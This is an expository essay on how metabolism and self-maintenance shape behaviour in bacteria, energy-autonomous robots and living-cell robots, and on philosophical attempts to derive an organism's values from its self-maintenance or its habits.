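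Overall, the receptor-like control led to survival from more starting conditions. Egbert notes that different settings might reverse this ranking, but each method would still lack information it needs, because the right response depends on both the food outside and the product inside, and each method detects only one.

A third control responded to the product's rate of change, adding food when the product fell and removing food when the product rose. This rate depends on both quantities, and the cell survived from more starting conditions under this control than under either of the first two. However, the third control sometimes held the cell just short of death, where a small disturbance could kill it. Using the third control when the product was low and the receptor-like one when it was high worked best, but this combination also had more room for tuning, with six adjustable parameters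 compared with two for each of the others.

Metabolism-based control also can't respond to a trace of food too faint to affect the metabolism, even though the trace may lead to a rich source. And because it responds only to immediate effects, it doesn't protect against a food that nourishes at first but poisons later. A receptor can help with either problem if one has evolved.

Egbert suggested a way to find out which kind of control a real species uses. Experimenters could starve some bacteria, overfeed others and then release both groups in the same food gradient. Under purely receptor-based control, both groups should swim in the same way. In his simulations, metabolism-based control made a cell's path depend on how well fed it was at the start.

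### One mutation instead of two

Suppose a mutation lets a bacterium digest a chemical that was previously useless to it. If its behaviour depends on fixed receptors, it will still swim past the chemical until a second mutation gives it a suitable receptor. If each mutation occurs independently in one cell in a million, both occur in only one cell in a trillion. A cell that steers by its metabolism needs only the first mutation, because it stops wherever its metabolism runs well.

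Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2012), in *Behavioral metabolution*, simulated how metabolism and behaviour affect each other. In one scenario, a cell met a chemical that opened up a new metabolic pathway, and the cell automatically became attracted to that chemical. It would then tend to stay where the pathway was useful, making the pathway more likely to persist. In another, adding a single chemical to the reactions changed the cell's strategy from selective stopping to climbing a gradient, which is more efficient. Changes in metabolism can therefore improve behaviour, and behaviour can expose the metabolism to new chemicals.

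The researchers designed the chemistry in these scenarios to include useful new reactions. The model shows that such a process is possible, but not how often a random chemical change would help a cell or attract it to something harmful.

### Bacteria that steer by their energy

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported experiments that seemed to rule out any role for metabolism in how *E. coli* moves towards chemicals. Some chemicals attracted the bacteria even though they could not metabolise them, while others that they metabolised extensively did not attract them. Glycerol was in the second group, but other researchers later found that *E. coli* does swim towards it at similar concentrations.

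The evidence is clearer in *A. brasilense*. Chemicals that resemble its foods don't attract it if it cannot metabolise them. If experimenters block its metabolism of one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards others. Foods that better support its growth attract it more strongly. Egbert and colleagues designed several of their 2010 experiments to reproduce these findings, so the model's agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

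*Bacterial aerotaxis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how bacteria find oxygen. Some have receptors that bind oxygen directly. *E. coli* instead has two receptors that monitor its energy supply. Aer responds to the flow of electrons through the reactions that release energy from food, and Tsr responds to the difference in voltage and acidity that these reactions maintain across the membrane. Both signal to the flagella through the proteins used in ordinary chemotaxis, so the behaviour is metabolism-dependent rather than metabolism-based.

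Metabolism may also affect behaviour more directly. *E. coli* is still capable of limited chemotaxis after researchers remove most of its usual signalling machinery. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts on the motor that turns the flagella and makes tumbling more likely, as the catalyst does in the 2010 model. Egbert and colleagues proposed that this effect might guide chemotaxis, but left the idea for others to test.

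Experiments on the gut bacterium *Campylobacter jejuni* test the prediction that a metabolic change can create a new attraction. Many strains swim towards the sugar fucose. Zhou, Garber and colleagues (2023), in *Campylobacter jejuni uses energy taxis and a dehydrogenase enzyme for l-fucose chemotaxis*, traced this attraction to FucX, an enzyme that transfers electrons from the sugar to a carrier molecule. Adding just the gene for FucX to a strain that neither uses fucose nor swims towards it made that strain swim towards the sugar. The attraction disappeared when the researchers disabled the bacterium's energy-sensing proteins. It also disappeared when they used up the carrier's electrons by other means, although they could not detect the expected change in the carrier when they compared strains with and without FucX.

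The same experiments show how an energy signal can mislead. Mutants that lack other enzymes in the fucose pathway still swim towards fucose, so the sugar can attract bacteria that cannot fully digest it. The attraction may even harm the bacteria. Breast milk leads to a lot of free fucose in an infant's gut, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this fucose draws fucose-using strains away from the gut wall, so that the infant's body flushes them out sooner. A bacterium that steers by its energy state is therefore still following a proxy for survival, though one more closely tied to survival than the brightness of a lamp.

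### Movement that comes from growth

In the 2010 model, the researchers connected metabolism to movement with a rule. Some simpler systems need no such rule, because the reaction that maintains them also moves them. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues describe simulated chemical spots that form when a substance V turns a food U into more of itself:

2V + U → 3V.

Both substances spread through the surrounding space. If there is more food (U) on one side of a spot, V forms faster there and the spot grows in that direction. It dies away on the other side, where food is scarcer, so the spot shifts towards the food. If U slowed the production of V, the same process would not carry the spot towards U. The spot's movement consists of growth and decay, so nobody could reverse its preference by swapping two wires, as one can with a Braitenberg vehicle.

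Physical oil droplets in a dish do something similar. A reaction at the droplet's surface changes the surface tension, and if the change is uneven, the resulting flow moves the droplet. The reaction runs faster in alkaline water, so the flow tends to turn the droplet towards more alkaline surroundings, where the reaction speeds up further. Some of these droplets carry their own fuel, but the experimenter supplies both the fuel and the oil, and the droplet does not rebuild either. When the reaction stops, the droplet stops moving but stays intact, whereas the simulated spot disappears when its reaction stops.

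### Robots that run on scarce energy

Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) distinguish two kinds of autonomy in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. An agent has *behavioural* autonomy to the extent that it sets its own goals and copes with its surroundings without help. It has *constitutive* autonomy if its internal processes keep producing and repairing the agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own charger has a little behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy.

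The EcoBots, which Ioannis Ieropoulos, John Greenman, Chris Melhuish and colleagues built in Bristol, get their energy from food. They run on *microbial fuel cells*, in which bacteria digest organic matter and release electrons to an electrode, producing a small electric current. *EcoBot-II: An artificial agent with a natural metabolism* (2005) describes the second robot, which had eight fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. When its builders fed it dead flies, it could move towards light and transmit temperature readings. The current was too weak for continuous movement, so the robot stored charge until it had enough for a short burst of activity. EcoBot-III, from 2010, had 48 smaller cells and could also take in food and get rid of waste.

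Energy is scarce for these robots, whereas the cells in the 2010 model use no energy to swim. An EcoBot that gets no food eventually stops. The living metabolism belongs to the bacteria, which reproduce and replace their own parts but don't build or mend the robot's motors, electrodes or frame. If the bacteria died, the robot would stop working but its body would remain intact, and an engineer could restart it with a fresh culture.

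In *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke used a simulation to study how a slowly changing energy supply can organise behaviour. Their wheeled robot moved around a square arena with two identical lights. An invisible charging area lay under one of them, chosen at random for each run. The robot's energy fell steadily until it entered this area, which instantly recharged it fully. Its neural network had no feedback connections or memory, so its movements depended only on its current sensor readings, one of which was its energy level. An evolutionary algorithm favoured robots that kept this level above zero.

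The researchers then held the best robot's energy at a series of fixed levels between 0 (empty) and 1 (full) and ran it ten times at each. Below about 0.4, it mostly made large loops that included both lights. Above about 0.7, it mostly circled close to one light. In between, it usually combined the two patterns. At 0.7, it settled into one kind of tight circling in 70 per cent of the runs, another kind in 20 per cent and a mixed pattern in 10 per cent.

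In normal operation, these patterns would make the robot search widely when its energy was low and stay near a light that had recharged it. The energy level changed about ten times more slowly than the robot's sensors and motors, so it still reflected whether the robot had recently found the charging area. This allowed the controller to respond to the past even though it had no memory of its own.

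In a second experiment, the charging area sometimes became harmful and drained the robot's energy, and the lights flickered when this happened. The researchers added small networks that learned to predict the robot's next sensor readings, and one of these networks became best at predicting the flicker. When that network took over, it switched the robot to a different rate of energy loss, and evolution had to find only this new rate. The robot then left the harmful light promptly and approached it again when it became safe. Even a random search for the rate quickly gave good results. The new task was much harder for robots with the original controller, and they tended to follow a fixed route that took them slightly closer to or further from the lights.

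Montebelli and colleagues compare this to a frightened person whose body reacts before any harm has occurred. But the robot's energy is only a number that affects its steering. When they held it at zero, the robot explored the arena instead of stopping. The robot also doesn't repair or produce itself, and its designers decided what recharges it and how fast its energy falls. Lowe, Montebelli, Ieropoulos and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (2010), where a model of a microbial fuel cell powered a simulated robot.

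### Bodies that can be damaged or rebuilt

A body can lose more than its energy supply. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with sensors distributed through them. They wanted a robot that could be easily damaged and could sense the damage, so that it would have a reason to regulate its own condition, whereas most engineers protect a robot by making it hard and strong. They later tried out the idea of vulnerability without a soft body, in an experiment with a digit-classifying network.

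The 2019 paper is a proposal and reports no working robot of this kind. Such a robot would be easy to damage, but that is different from having a metabolism. A soft robot could lie in a cupboard for a year without harm, whereas a living cell, unless it is dormant, has to keep replacing its parts because they break down continuously. A system is called *precarious* if the processes that make it up would run down when it stopped sustaining them. A soft robot would be precarious only if its material decayed and the robot had to renew it.

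*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University, describes robots made of bars that lengthen and shorten and join together with magnets at their ends. Single bars crawled and combined into flat shapes, which folded into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedral robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which increased its speed downhill by more than 66 per cent. The robots could also shed broken parts and take replacements from their surroundings or from other robots.

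These machines use the material they take in to grow and to replace parts of themselves, which an EcoBot cannot do. But they take in finished bars that people have made, complete with motors and batteries. An animal digests its food into small molecules and builds tissue from them, whereas the tetrahedron could not make a bar from anything simpler. It also does not have to keep taking in bars to remain a tetrahedron. In the demonstrations, no internal variable made a robot look for parts when it was short of them, so its behaviour did not depend on its need to renew itself.

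### Robots made of living cells

Another approach is to start with material that already has a metabolism. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues discuss *xenobots*, small moving bodies made from *Xenopus* frog cells. Kriegman describes them as able to power, repair and replicate themselves. The builders used computer simulations to choose a shape likely to produce interesting movement, such as travelling forwards.

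In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added neurons to a related kind of living robot. They cut a piece of tissue from an early frog embryo. Before the tissue closed into a ball, which takes about half an hour, they placed inside it a clump of cells that would develop into neurons. By the third day, the ball had grown beating hairs called cilia and begun to swim. The neurons sent out branches to one another and towards the surface, and imaging showed that they were active. The researchers called the result a *neurobot*, and no two neurobots had the same arrangement of neurons.

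The researchers filmed 46 neurobots and 48 similar bodies without neurons for half an hour each. The neurobots tended to be more active and to follow more complex paths. This suggests that the neurons influence movement, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers had trouble keeping the neurobots in focus as they moved and could not collect enough repeated recordings to match particular neural activity to particular movements.

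Researchers expected a drug that causes seizures to affect only the neurobots, but the bodies without neurons reacted more strongly, according to *Scientists build living ‘neurobots’ that grow their own neural networks* (Advanced Science News, 2026). Most of the bodies without neurons moved less, while some neurobots sped up and others slowed down. The drug evidently also acts on cells other than neurons, which makes it hard to isolate what the neurons contribute.

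Neurobots have more of a metabolism than any of the other machines. Their builders combine tissues from a frog, whose cells release energy from stored yolk, maintain themselves and die when the yolk runs out. Neurobots don't eat, so they live for about nine or ten days, and nobody has shown that swimming helps them live longer. Unlike the simulated cells of 2010, which stop where they can feed, neurobots have a real metabolism, but it may not affect where they go. One could test this by slightly reducing the energy available to some neurobots, putting them in a dish with better conditions at one end, and seeing whether they gather there more often than untreated ones.

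## Deriving values from self-maintenance

The frog cells in a neurobot die when their yolk runs out, so it is natural to call the yolk good for them. A tradition in philosophy and theoretical biology holds that this is more than a figure of speech. If a system has to keep producing itself in order to exist, then some things really are good or bad for it, even if nobody is watching. The argument has five steps:

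1. A living system exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself from material and energy in its surroundings.
2. It can fail to do this, and if it fails for long enough it ceases to exist.
3. Some events therefore help it to continue and others hinder it.
4. Which events help and which hinder depends on the system's own organisation, not on what an observer or designer wants.
5. Whatever helps the system to continue is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.

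Few biologists would disagree with most of this. The dispute is about whether something that helps a system to continue is therefore good for it, and about which systems rebuild themselves in the relevant sense.

### Needful freedom and the mother-value

Hans Jonas, from whom Di Paolo took his view of the organism, compared living things with stones. A stone remains the same stone because its matter stays in place, whereas an organism keeps its form while its matter is constantly replaced. The organism is free in that it does not depend on any particular atoms, but it keeps this freedom only by continually taking in new ones. Jonas called this condition *needful freedom*. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) quotes him as writing that an organism's existence depends on "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all".

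Jonas used the idea against cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and animals, whose founders thought that feedback could explain purpose. He imagined a person steering a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is the person's. If a device steers instead, the torpedo may hit the ship just as reliably, but the purpose still belongs to whoever launched it, because the torpedo needs nothing. Ashby could see no difference in behaviour between an automatic gun and one with a human crew. Jonas could agree, because on his account the crew differs from the machine in having needs.

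He also thought that physics would never reveal this difference. A god who knew only the position and motion of every particle would see matter streaming through a region of space and have no reason to count that region as an individual. People recognise organisms as individuals because people are alive too. The argument is hard to use in robotics because it rests partly on our experience of being alive, which nobody can measure in a machine.

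The theory of autopoiesis, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s, described living systems without depending on such experience. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that Maturana and Varela at first called living systems purposeless machines and treated talk of goals as something an observer adds.

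Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, which appeared in 2002 after his death, he and Andreas Weber combined autopoiesis with Jonas's philosophy. They argued that a system that produces itself has a basic purpose, to maintain its own identity, and that other things acquire value according to how they help or hinder this. Sugar, for example, becomes food only when there is a bacterium that can live on it. On this view, survival is the "mother-value" from which an organism's other values derive.

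### Why self-production is not enough

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo accepted much of this argument but found a gap in it. A network of reactions either produces itself or doesn't, so a bacterium surrounded by sugar and a starving one with ten minutes left to live are equally autopoietic. The theory implies that death would be bad for both, but it gives no basis for saying that the starving one is worse off or would do well to move. Self-production also doesn't guarantee that a cell will respond to danger. A cell might survive many disturbances without responding to any of them, then die from the next one.

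Di Paolo's remedy was to require *adaptivity* as well. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that carry it towards the limits of its viability and changes that carry it away from them. When it is close enough to a limit, it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous changes. A bacterium that swims towards food when it is running short of energy meets this requirement, even though it is still well within its limits. Ashby's homeostat, by contrast, did nothing until a magnet had swung too far.

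Adaptivity lets things be better or worse for an organism by degrees, and lets it make mistakes and survive them. But Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the definition of adaptivity doesn't specify, among other things, how close to the limit is "close enough" or how to measure a tendency to approach it. They built a model in which one can calculate both.

### A model cell with norms of its own

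The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem distinguished establishing a norm from following one. Earlier models usually dealt with only one. In some, a designer set the limits of survival and an agent learned to stay within them. In others, a simulated metabolism produced the limits, but the agent did not respond to them.

A limit can come from a cell's chemistry without anyone choosing it. Barandiaran and Egbert give the example of a cell that bursts above 57 °C because its reactions produce waste faster than the waste can leave. Different reactions would have given a different limit. Their own model has a single reaction, in which a catalyst A turns food F into more of itself:

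2A + F ↔ 3A.

The catalyst also decays. If A and F stand for the two concentrations, then with the constants they chose,

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

The middle term is the production of A from food, the cubed term is the reverse reaction, and the last term is decay. Producing A requires two existing molecules of A, so production falls off faster than decay as A becomes scarce. A cell with very little of this catalyst therefore declines even in conditions where a healthy cell would thrive.

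With food fixed at 1.4, the amount of catalyst stays constant at three levels: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 ends up at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 loses all its catalyst. If food stays below about 1.10, every cell dies, however much catalyst it starts with. These thresholds follow from the reaction and divide the cell's possible conditions into regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will live if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it is alive but will die unless its surroundings change. In the *terminal* region, it is still alive but no change in its surroundings can save it, perhaps because its membrane cannot let food in fast enough.

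The table applies the equation to five cells, on the assumption that food inside a cell can never rise above 2.

| Catalyst (A) | Food (F) | What happens | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | A rises to 7.57 | Viable |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | A falls to zero unless F soon rises above about 1.56 | Precarious |
| 5 | 1.0 | A falls to zero unless F rises above about 1.10 in time | Precarious |
| 1 | 1.4 | A falls to zero, since only an F above 2.15 could save the cell | Terminal |
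| 0 | Any level | A stays at zero | Dead |

"Precarious" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this literature. Even a cell in the viable region is precarious in the usual sense, because its catalyst would run down if the reaction stopped.

Some states in the precarious region are more urgent than others. If food is at 1.0, a cell with 5 units of catalyst has about 5.8 units of time before even the maximum amount of food would come too late, while a cell with 1.5 units has about 0.7. Barandiaran and Egbert express this urgency as a *normative field*, which gives, for each point in the precarious region, the smallest constant increase in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. In the viable region the field is zero, because the cell doesn't have to do anything.

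They then let the cell swim. Its behaviour is *norm-following* if its effect on the food supply correlates positively with the field, so a starving cell follows the norm by moving to where there is more food. In one version, the cell runs and tumbles like *E. coli* and measures, with some error, whether food is increasing. One cell twice moved the wrong way and still survived. Another was moving up the gradient by the end but died because it had too little catalyst left. The model thus distinguishes making a mistake from dying, which the all-or-nothing standard of autopoiesis could not do.

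In a simpler version, the cell swims straight towards the richest spot but can still die before reaching it. According to the equations, if a cell starts with 3 units of catalyst where food is at 1.0 and swims at the speed used in the model, its catalyst drops to about 2.7, then recovers. A cell that starts in the same place with 2 units dies on the way. Barandiaran and Egbert call the second cell's starting point part of the *futile* region. Unlike in the terminal region, the same cell could have survived there if it had swum faster or the gradient had been steeper.

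The definition of norm-following is broad because it concerns only the effect of the behaviour. The simulated chemical spots that drift towards food as they grow would probably qualify too. The swimming cell responds to food and not to its own catalyst, so it would swim the same way even if more food were bad for it. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that such a cell is insensitive to its own norms, and they suggest making its movement depend on A, as in metabolism-based chemotaxis. They do not present the cell as a complete agent, since a single reaction is not enough to make an individual.

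### What a correlation is worth

If some conditions are good for a system, information about those conditions should matter to it in a way that other information does not. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert developed a measure of this in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They compare how well a system normally maintains itself with how well it does after the correlation between it and its surroundings is scrambled, and define the value of the information as the viability lost.

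In a hypothetical example, a large number of cells each have food on their left or right with equal probability. Each cell's internal chemistry determines which way it swims, and 90 per cent of cells swim towards the food. Only cells that find food survive. An experimenter then scrambles the correlation between internal state and food location by giving each cell the internal state of another cell picked at random. The overall mix of internal states and food locations stays the same, but only half the cells now swim towards the food. Survival falls from 90 to 50 per cent, so the correlation was worth 40 percentage points.

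The measure also separates meaningful information from the rest. In this example, the correlation between cell and food amounts to about 0.53 bits. Suppose the cell's chemistry also registers perfectly whether the dish is warm or cold, and both are equally likely. That adds one bit, but scrambling it would not affect the cell's survival. The cell then has 1.53 bits of information about its surroundings, of which only 0.53 are meaningful to it. The value of information can also be negative. If breast-milk fucose attracts *Campylobacter* to a place where the gut flushes it out, the bacterium would live longer without the correlation.

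Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by how low the system's entropy remains, whereas this example uses survival. A living cell stays within a narrow range of states but drifts into many others once it dies. A rock also stays much the same for a long time, but scrambling its correlations with its surroundings hardly affects it, so it has almost no meaningful information.

Whether information has positive or negative value depends on the period considered. Information that leads a cell to a slow poison may have positive value over an hour and negative value over a day. Using this measure also means assuming that the system's persistence is the standard of value. The measure can show which correlations help a system persist, but not that persisting is good for the system.

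### Flames, thermostats and who benefits

A candle flame's heat melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. The flame maintains itself this way and goes out if the process fails, so by the five-step argument, oxygen seems to be good for it. A thermostat poses the opposite problem, because it regulates the room's temperature but doesn't depend on that temperature to exist.

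Requiring adaptivity excludes both the thermostat and the flame. The thermostat has nothing at stake in what it regulates. The flame draws in fresh air as hot gas rises from it, but it does not draw in more when oxygen runs short. A lantern with a sensor that opens a vent whenever the flame dims is a harder case. The lantern as a whole responds to a threat to the flame, so one has to explain why the flame still has no interests.

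Supporters of the *organisational account* of biological purpose, including Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, can answer that the flame did not make the vent and does not maintain it. They describe organisms in terms of *constraints*, structures that channel a process without being used up by it, such as a blood vessel or an enzyme. In an organism, the constraints maintain one another. The heart pumps blood through the vessels, some of which supply the heart. In the lantern, the vent and the sensor would last for years after the flame went out.

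Mossio and Bich argued in 2017 that this mutual dependence is what makes an organism purposive. An organism's activity helps maintain the conditions for its own existence, so what it does can explain why it exists. This would give it a goal that doesn't depend on an observer or on feelings. They were less sure which systems qualify. According to García-Valdecasas, they considered, somewhat reluctantly, that simpler self-maintaining structures might also determine themselves to some extent.

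García-Valdecasas objects that neither autopoiesis nor the organisational account identifies anyone who benefits. Three molecules can form a cycle in which each speeds up the production of the next, and the third speeds up the production of the first. The cycle makes more and more molecules of each type, but the new molecules are not the old ones, and neither a type of molecule nor the set can be better or worse off. Maturana and Varela excluded such cycles because they don't make their own boundary. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion arbitrary because the theory claims to define life by its organisation, not its materials.

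He also separates the effects of a part from its purpose. A heart makes both circulation and heart attacks possible, but only circulation is its purpose, he argues, because it does the organism good. Defenders of the organisational account can reply that circulation helps to maintain the heart and the rest of the body, whereas heart attacks do the reverse. This distinguishes the two effects well enough, but it does not establish that maintaining the body is good for anyone, which was García-Valdecasas's main complaint.

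His preferred alternative comes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who described a hypothetical molecular system called an *autogen*. Some of its molecules help to produce one another, and a by-product of their reactions assembles into a shell that encloses them and stops the reactions before they use up their raw material. If the shell breaks where there is fresh material, the reactions restart and build a new one. García-Valdecasas contrasts this with flames and whirlpools, which he thinks tend to exhaust the energy that drives them as fast as possible, though physicists dispute whether that is a general law. The autogen's reactions and the assembly of its shell limit each other, and he regards the whole that they preserve as the beneficiary.

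An autogen is a better candidate than a flame for a thing that protects itself, but it has the same gap that García-Valdecasas finds in his opponents' theories. One can describe it completely as two reactions that start and stop each other, without mentioning a benefit. He considers and rejects the charge that the theory assumes benefit from the outset. A closed autogen is also inert, so until something breaks it, it needs less from its surroundings than a flame does. If need gives an organism a stake in the world, as Jonas thought, this is a strange feature for a model of the first beneficiary.

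### From keeping going to ought

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The fact that a cell keeps itself going seems to imply only that it will die without food, not that it ought to find some.

Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Immanuel Kant. They derive the norm from what makes the system's existence possible, rather than from what it happens to do. They compare this to the rule against lying: if everyone lied all the time, nobody could communicate, so anyone who communicates is subject to a norm of truthfulness. Similarly, a cell that could not obtain food would not exist, and so could not have norms.

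This gives the cell a standard that it can fail to meet, which is more than Hume's objection might lead one to expect. But the standard is conditional, because the cell needs more food if it is to continue. Similarly, a bridge must not carry more than a certain weight if it is to stay up. This limit follows from the bridge's own structure, and an engineer can calculate it as exactly as the thresholds in the table, but nobody concludes that the bridge has an interest in standing.

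In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch raised a related problem for theories that derive the norms of action from what it takes to be an agent. Even if agents must follow certain rules to be agents, one may ask why anybody should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", something very similar that isn't bound by those rules. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal but don't give anyone a reason to play.

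A defender can reply that a bacterium can't opt out of the standard, because it has to keep rebuilding itself or stop existing, whereas the bridge can stand idle. This difference is real and explains why the standard applies to the bacterium throughout its life, but it doesn't show that meeting the standard is worthwhile. The last step of the argument therefore looks more like a definition of "good for" than a discovery about organisms. A definition may be enough for this literature, because its notion of value implies no duty to look after bacteria. Anyone who wants more has to appeal, as Jonas did, to our own experience of needing things.

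### Whether history fixes purposes

Many philosophers trace biological norms to evolutionary history. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends the view that a trait's function is what it did in earlier generations that explains why natural selection preserved it. Pumping blood is a function of the heart, and making a thumping noise is not, because only the pumping helped ancestral animals leave more offspring. The theory also accounts for malfunction, since a heart too damaged to pump is still supposed to pump because of its ancestry.

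On the organisational account, an organ malfunctions when it fails to do what the other organs need. According to Barandiaran and Rama, the liver, lungs and veins can maintain themselves only if the heart pumps at a certain rate. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the order of explanation in Millikan's theory, in which a trait has a function because evolution selected it. On their view, evolution selected the trait because it already did something for the organism.

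Suppose chance collisions assembled an exact copy of a bacterium. It would have no ancestors, so none of its parts would have a function in Millikan's sense, yet it would starve without sugar like any other bacterium. This favours the organisational account over Millikan's if the question is what is good for the bacterium now. History can help explain why an organism has a mechanism at all. A moth that circles a lamp until it is exhausted may have inherited the mechanism from ancestors that steered successfully by distant lights, but its present organisation explains why the lamp is bad for it. The two theories conflict only if each is meant to account for every biological norm.

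Reproduction is harder for the organisational account to explain. A salmon's ovaries do nothing to keep the salmon alive, and many salmon die soon after spawning. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) that parent and offspring belong to one self-maintaining organisation that extends over time, which gives ovaries a function. But if the self-maintaining organisation is the lineage, spawning is good for the lineage, and it is no longer clear that the individual salmon's good has any special standing.

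### Acting against survival

Other organisms besides salmon act against their own survival. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and people smoke, climb dangerous mountains and go on hunger strike. If survival is the mother-value, from which other values derive, it is surprising that those values so often conflict with it.

Deriving values from self-maintenance can account for some self-destructive behaviour, because a norm must be possible to break. A cell that swims away from food fails by its own standard, and its failure is not evidence against that standard. The same might be said of a smoker, but it is much less convincing for a hunger striker, who may fully understand the danger and would regard giving in as the failure. Calling the strike an error means replacing the striker's own standard with one that an observer has derived from physiology, and the argument was meant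 to avoid relying on an observer's standard.

A defender could reply that the striker's commitments, though they no longer serve survival, grew out of values that once did. That may be true, but this history does not make survival the standard by which the commitments now succeed or fail. Survival also cannot settle a choice between two safe options, because the normative field is zero throughout the viable region.

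### Habits as a second source of norms

Di Paolo had proposed another source of values in 2003. He suggested that a robot with goals of its own would need a way of life, but not necessarily a metabolism. Jonas's argument depends on a form that lasts only through continual activity, and a living body may not be the only such form. A habit also lasts only as long as something keeps performing it. If a robot had habits that could die out, and acted to preserve them, it would have something to lose even without a metabolism.

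A single habit is too little to ground norms. Barandiaran and Rama say that it resembles a parasite more than a subject, and the comparison fits the simulated robots whose habits could drain their own batteries. They locate norms in a large web of interdependent habits. Walking to the fridge, opening it and pouring a drink each depend on the success of the step before, and all of them belong to wider activities such as entertaining friends. An action is good or bad according to its effect on the web that makes up the agent's way of life. Norms of behaviour would then come from the web's self-maintenance, much as metabolic norms come from a cell's.

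Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a temporary *attractor*. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state or pattern towards which a system tends, as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. A goal shapes which habits an agent uses and how it combines them, and it dissolves once the agent has satisfied it. They don't count every attractor as a goal, because then an agent could never fail. Wherever it ended up would by definition have been its goal, and every organism's ultimate goal would be to die. An agent can also have a goal it cannot reach. For example, a migrating bird may keep heading for a breeding ground that climate change has made uninhabitable.

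They illustrate this with a ball on an elastic blanket. The slope guides the ball, but the ball's weight also stretches the blanket and changes the slopes ahead. Similarly, an agent's actions change the conditions that guide its later actions. They recognise that the comparison is imperfect, because the ball just goes where the slope takes it, while an agent has to help shape the blanket.

On their account, behaviour is goal-directed only if a goal shapes it from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note bends down in order to pick it up, but was not walking down the street in order to find it. The agent must also be able to compensate for disturbances or change its method along the way. Finally, success or failure must affect what happens next. After success, the agent moves on to something else that matters to it. After failure, it adjusts its attempt, tries another method or gives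 up, and giving up has after-effects such as frustration or relief. A machine that stops at its target, or repeats a failed movement forever, does not meet this last condition.

The goals form a hierarchy in which each is a means to a wider one. Barandiaran and Rama describe a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can look for the drink in the fridge, at a shop or in a café. If the fridge is empty, only one means has failed and the guest can try another. If every source fails, the goal of having that drink fails too, and the guest needs another way to feel at ease among friends. An error is more serious the further up the hierarchy its effects reach.

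Infants who make the A-not-B error fit this scheme. They reach competently to the old hiding place, but the movement no longer serves their goal of getting the toy. This mismatch makes the reach a failure, so there is no need to refer to survival or to what natural selection favoured. The delay needed to produce the error also grows with age, from about three seconds at eight months to five at ten months. This would be expected if older infants can keep the movement in line with the goal for longer, though other explanations of the error also predict it.

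This account explains the hunger strike better than the mother-value does, because a way of life can include commitments that outweigh staying alive. It also explains why an agent might care which of two safe places it lives in. But Barandiaran and Rama take all their examples from living animals, and they describe the web of habits as supported by the organism's biology and contributing to it. Their examples don't test the further claim that a web of habits could ground norms in something that is not alive.

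Those who derive value from metabolism have to explain how a need for food and energy gives rise to standards that ignore survival or oppose it. They also have to explain why rebuilding the body's material matters so much if metabolism preserves only a form. A metabolism can fail, but so can a habit, so they need another reason why losing a body is a loss to someone when losing a habit isn't.

Those who derive value from habits have to say what counts as the death of a way of life. Converts, emigrants and recovering addicts all lose large parts of their webs of habits, and may be glad to. If the standard is preserving the web, recovery from a severe addiction seems very bad for the addict. If the standard is preserving a wider web that the addiction was damaging, these theorists need a way to identify that web without first deciding which habits are good for the person. In the model cell,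 anyone who knows the food supply can calculate the amount of catalyst below which the cell will die. A theory of habits needs a comparable threshold, but Barandiaran and Rama leave the mathematics of goals for later work.

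## Judging whether a value belongs to the robot or to its designer

Di Paolo and Iizuka simulated an agent with a part that set its goals, to show what is wrong with this obvious way of building a robot that sets its own. They added an external signal to a task of Randall Beer's, similar to the one in which Williams's robots had to tell falling circles from diamonds. The agent had to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds when the signal was 0, and do the reverse when it was 1.

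The agent detected the shapes with a fan of rays, each registering only whether something crossed it. Such crude sensors leave a lot of ambiguity, so one output of the agent's CTRNN could widen or narrow the fan. This control was important for evolving agents that could switch between the two tasks. The best of them succeeded at either task more than 85 per cent of the time, over a fairly wide range of sizes.

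At this stage the experimenter still chose the goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka then designed a circuit of two neurons to supply the signal instead. The circuit oscillates when nothing is in view. When a shape appears, input from the sensors stops the oscillation, and the neuron that provides the signal settles at a high or low firing rate, depending on the point the cycle had reached. The agent catches some circles and diamonds and avoids others, so an observer might call it capricious.

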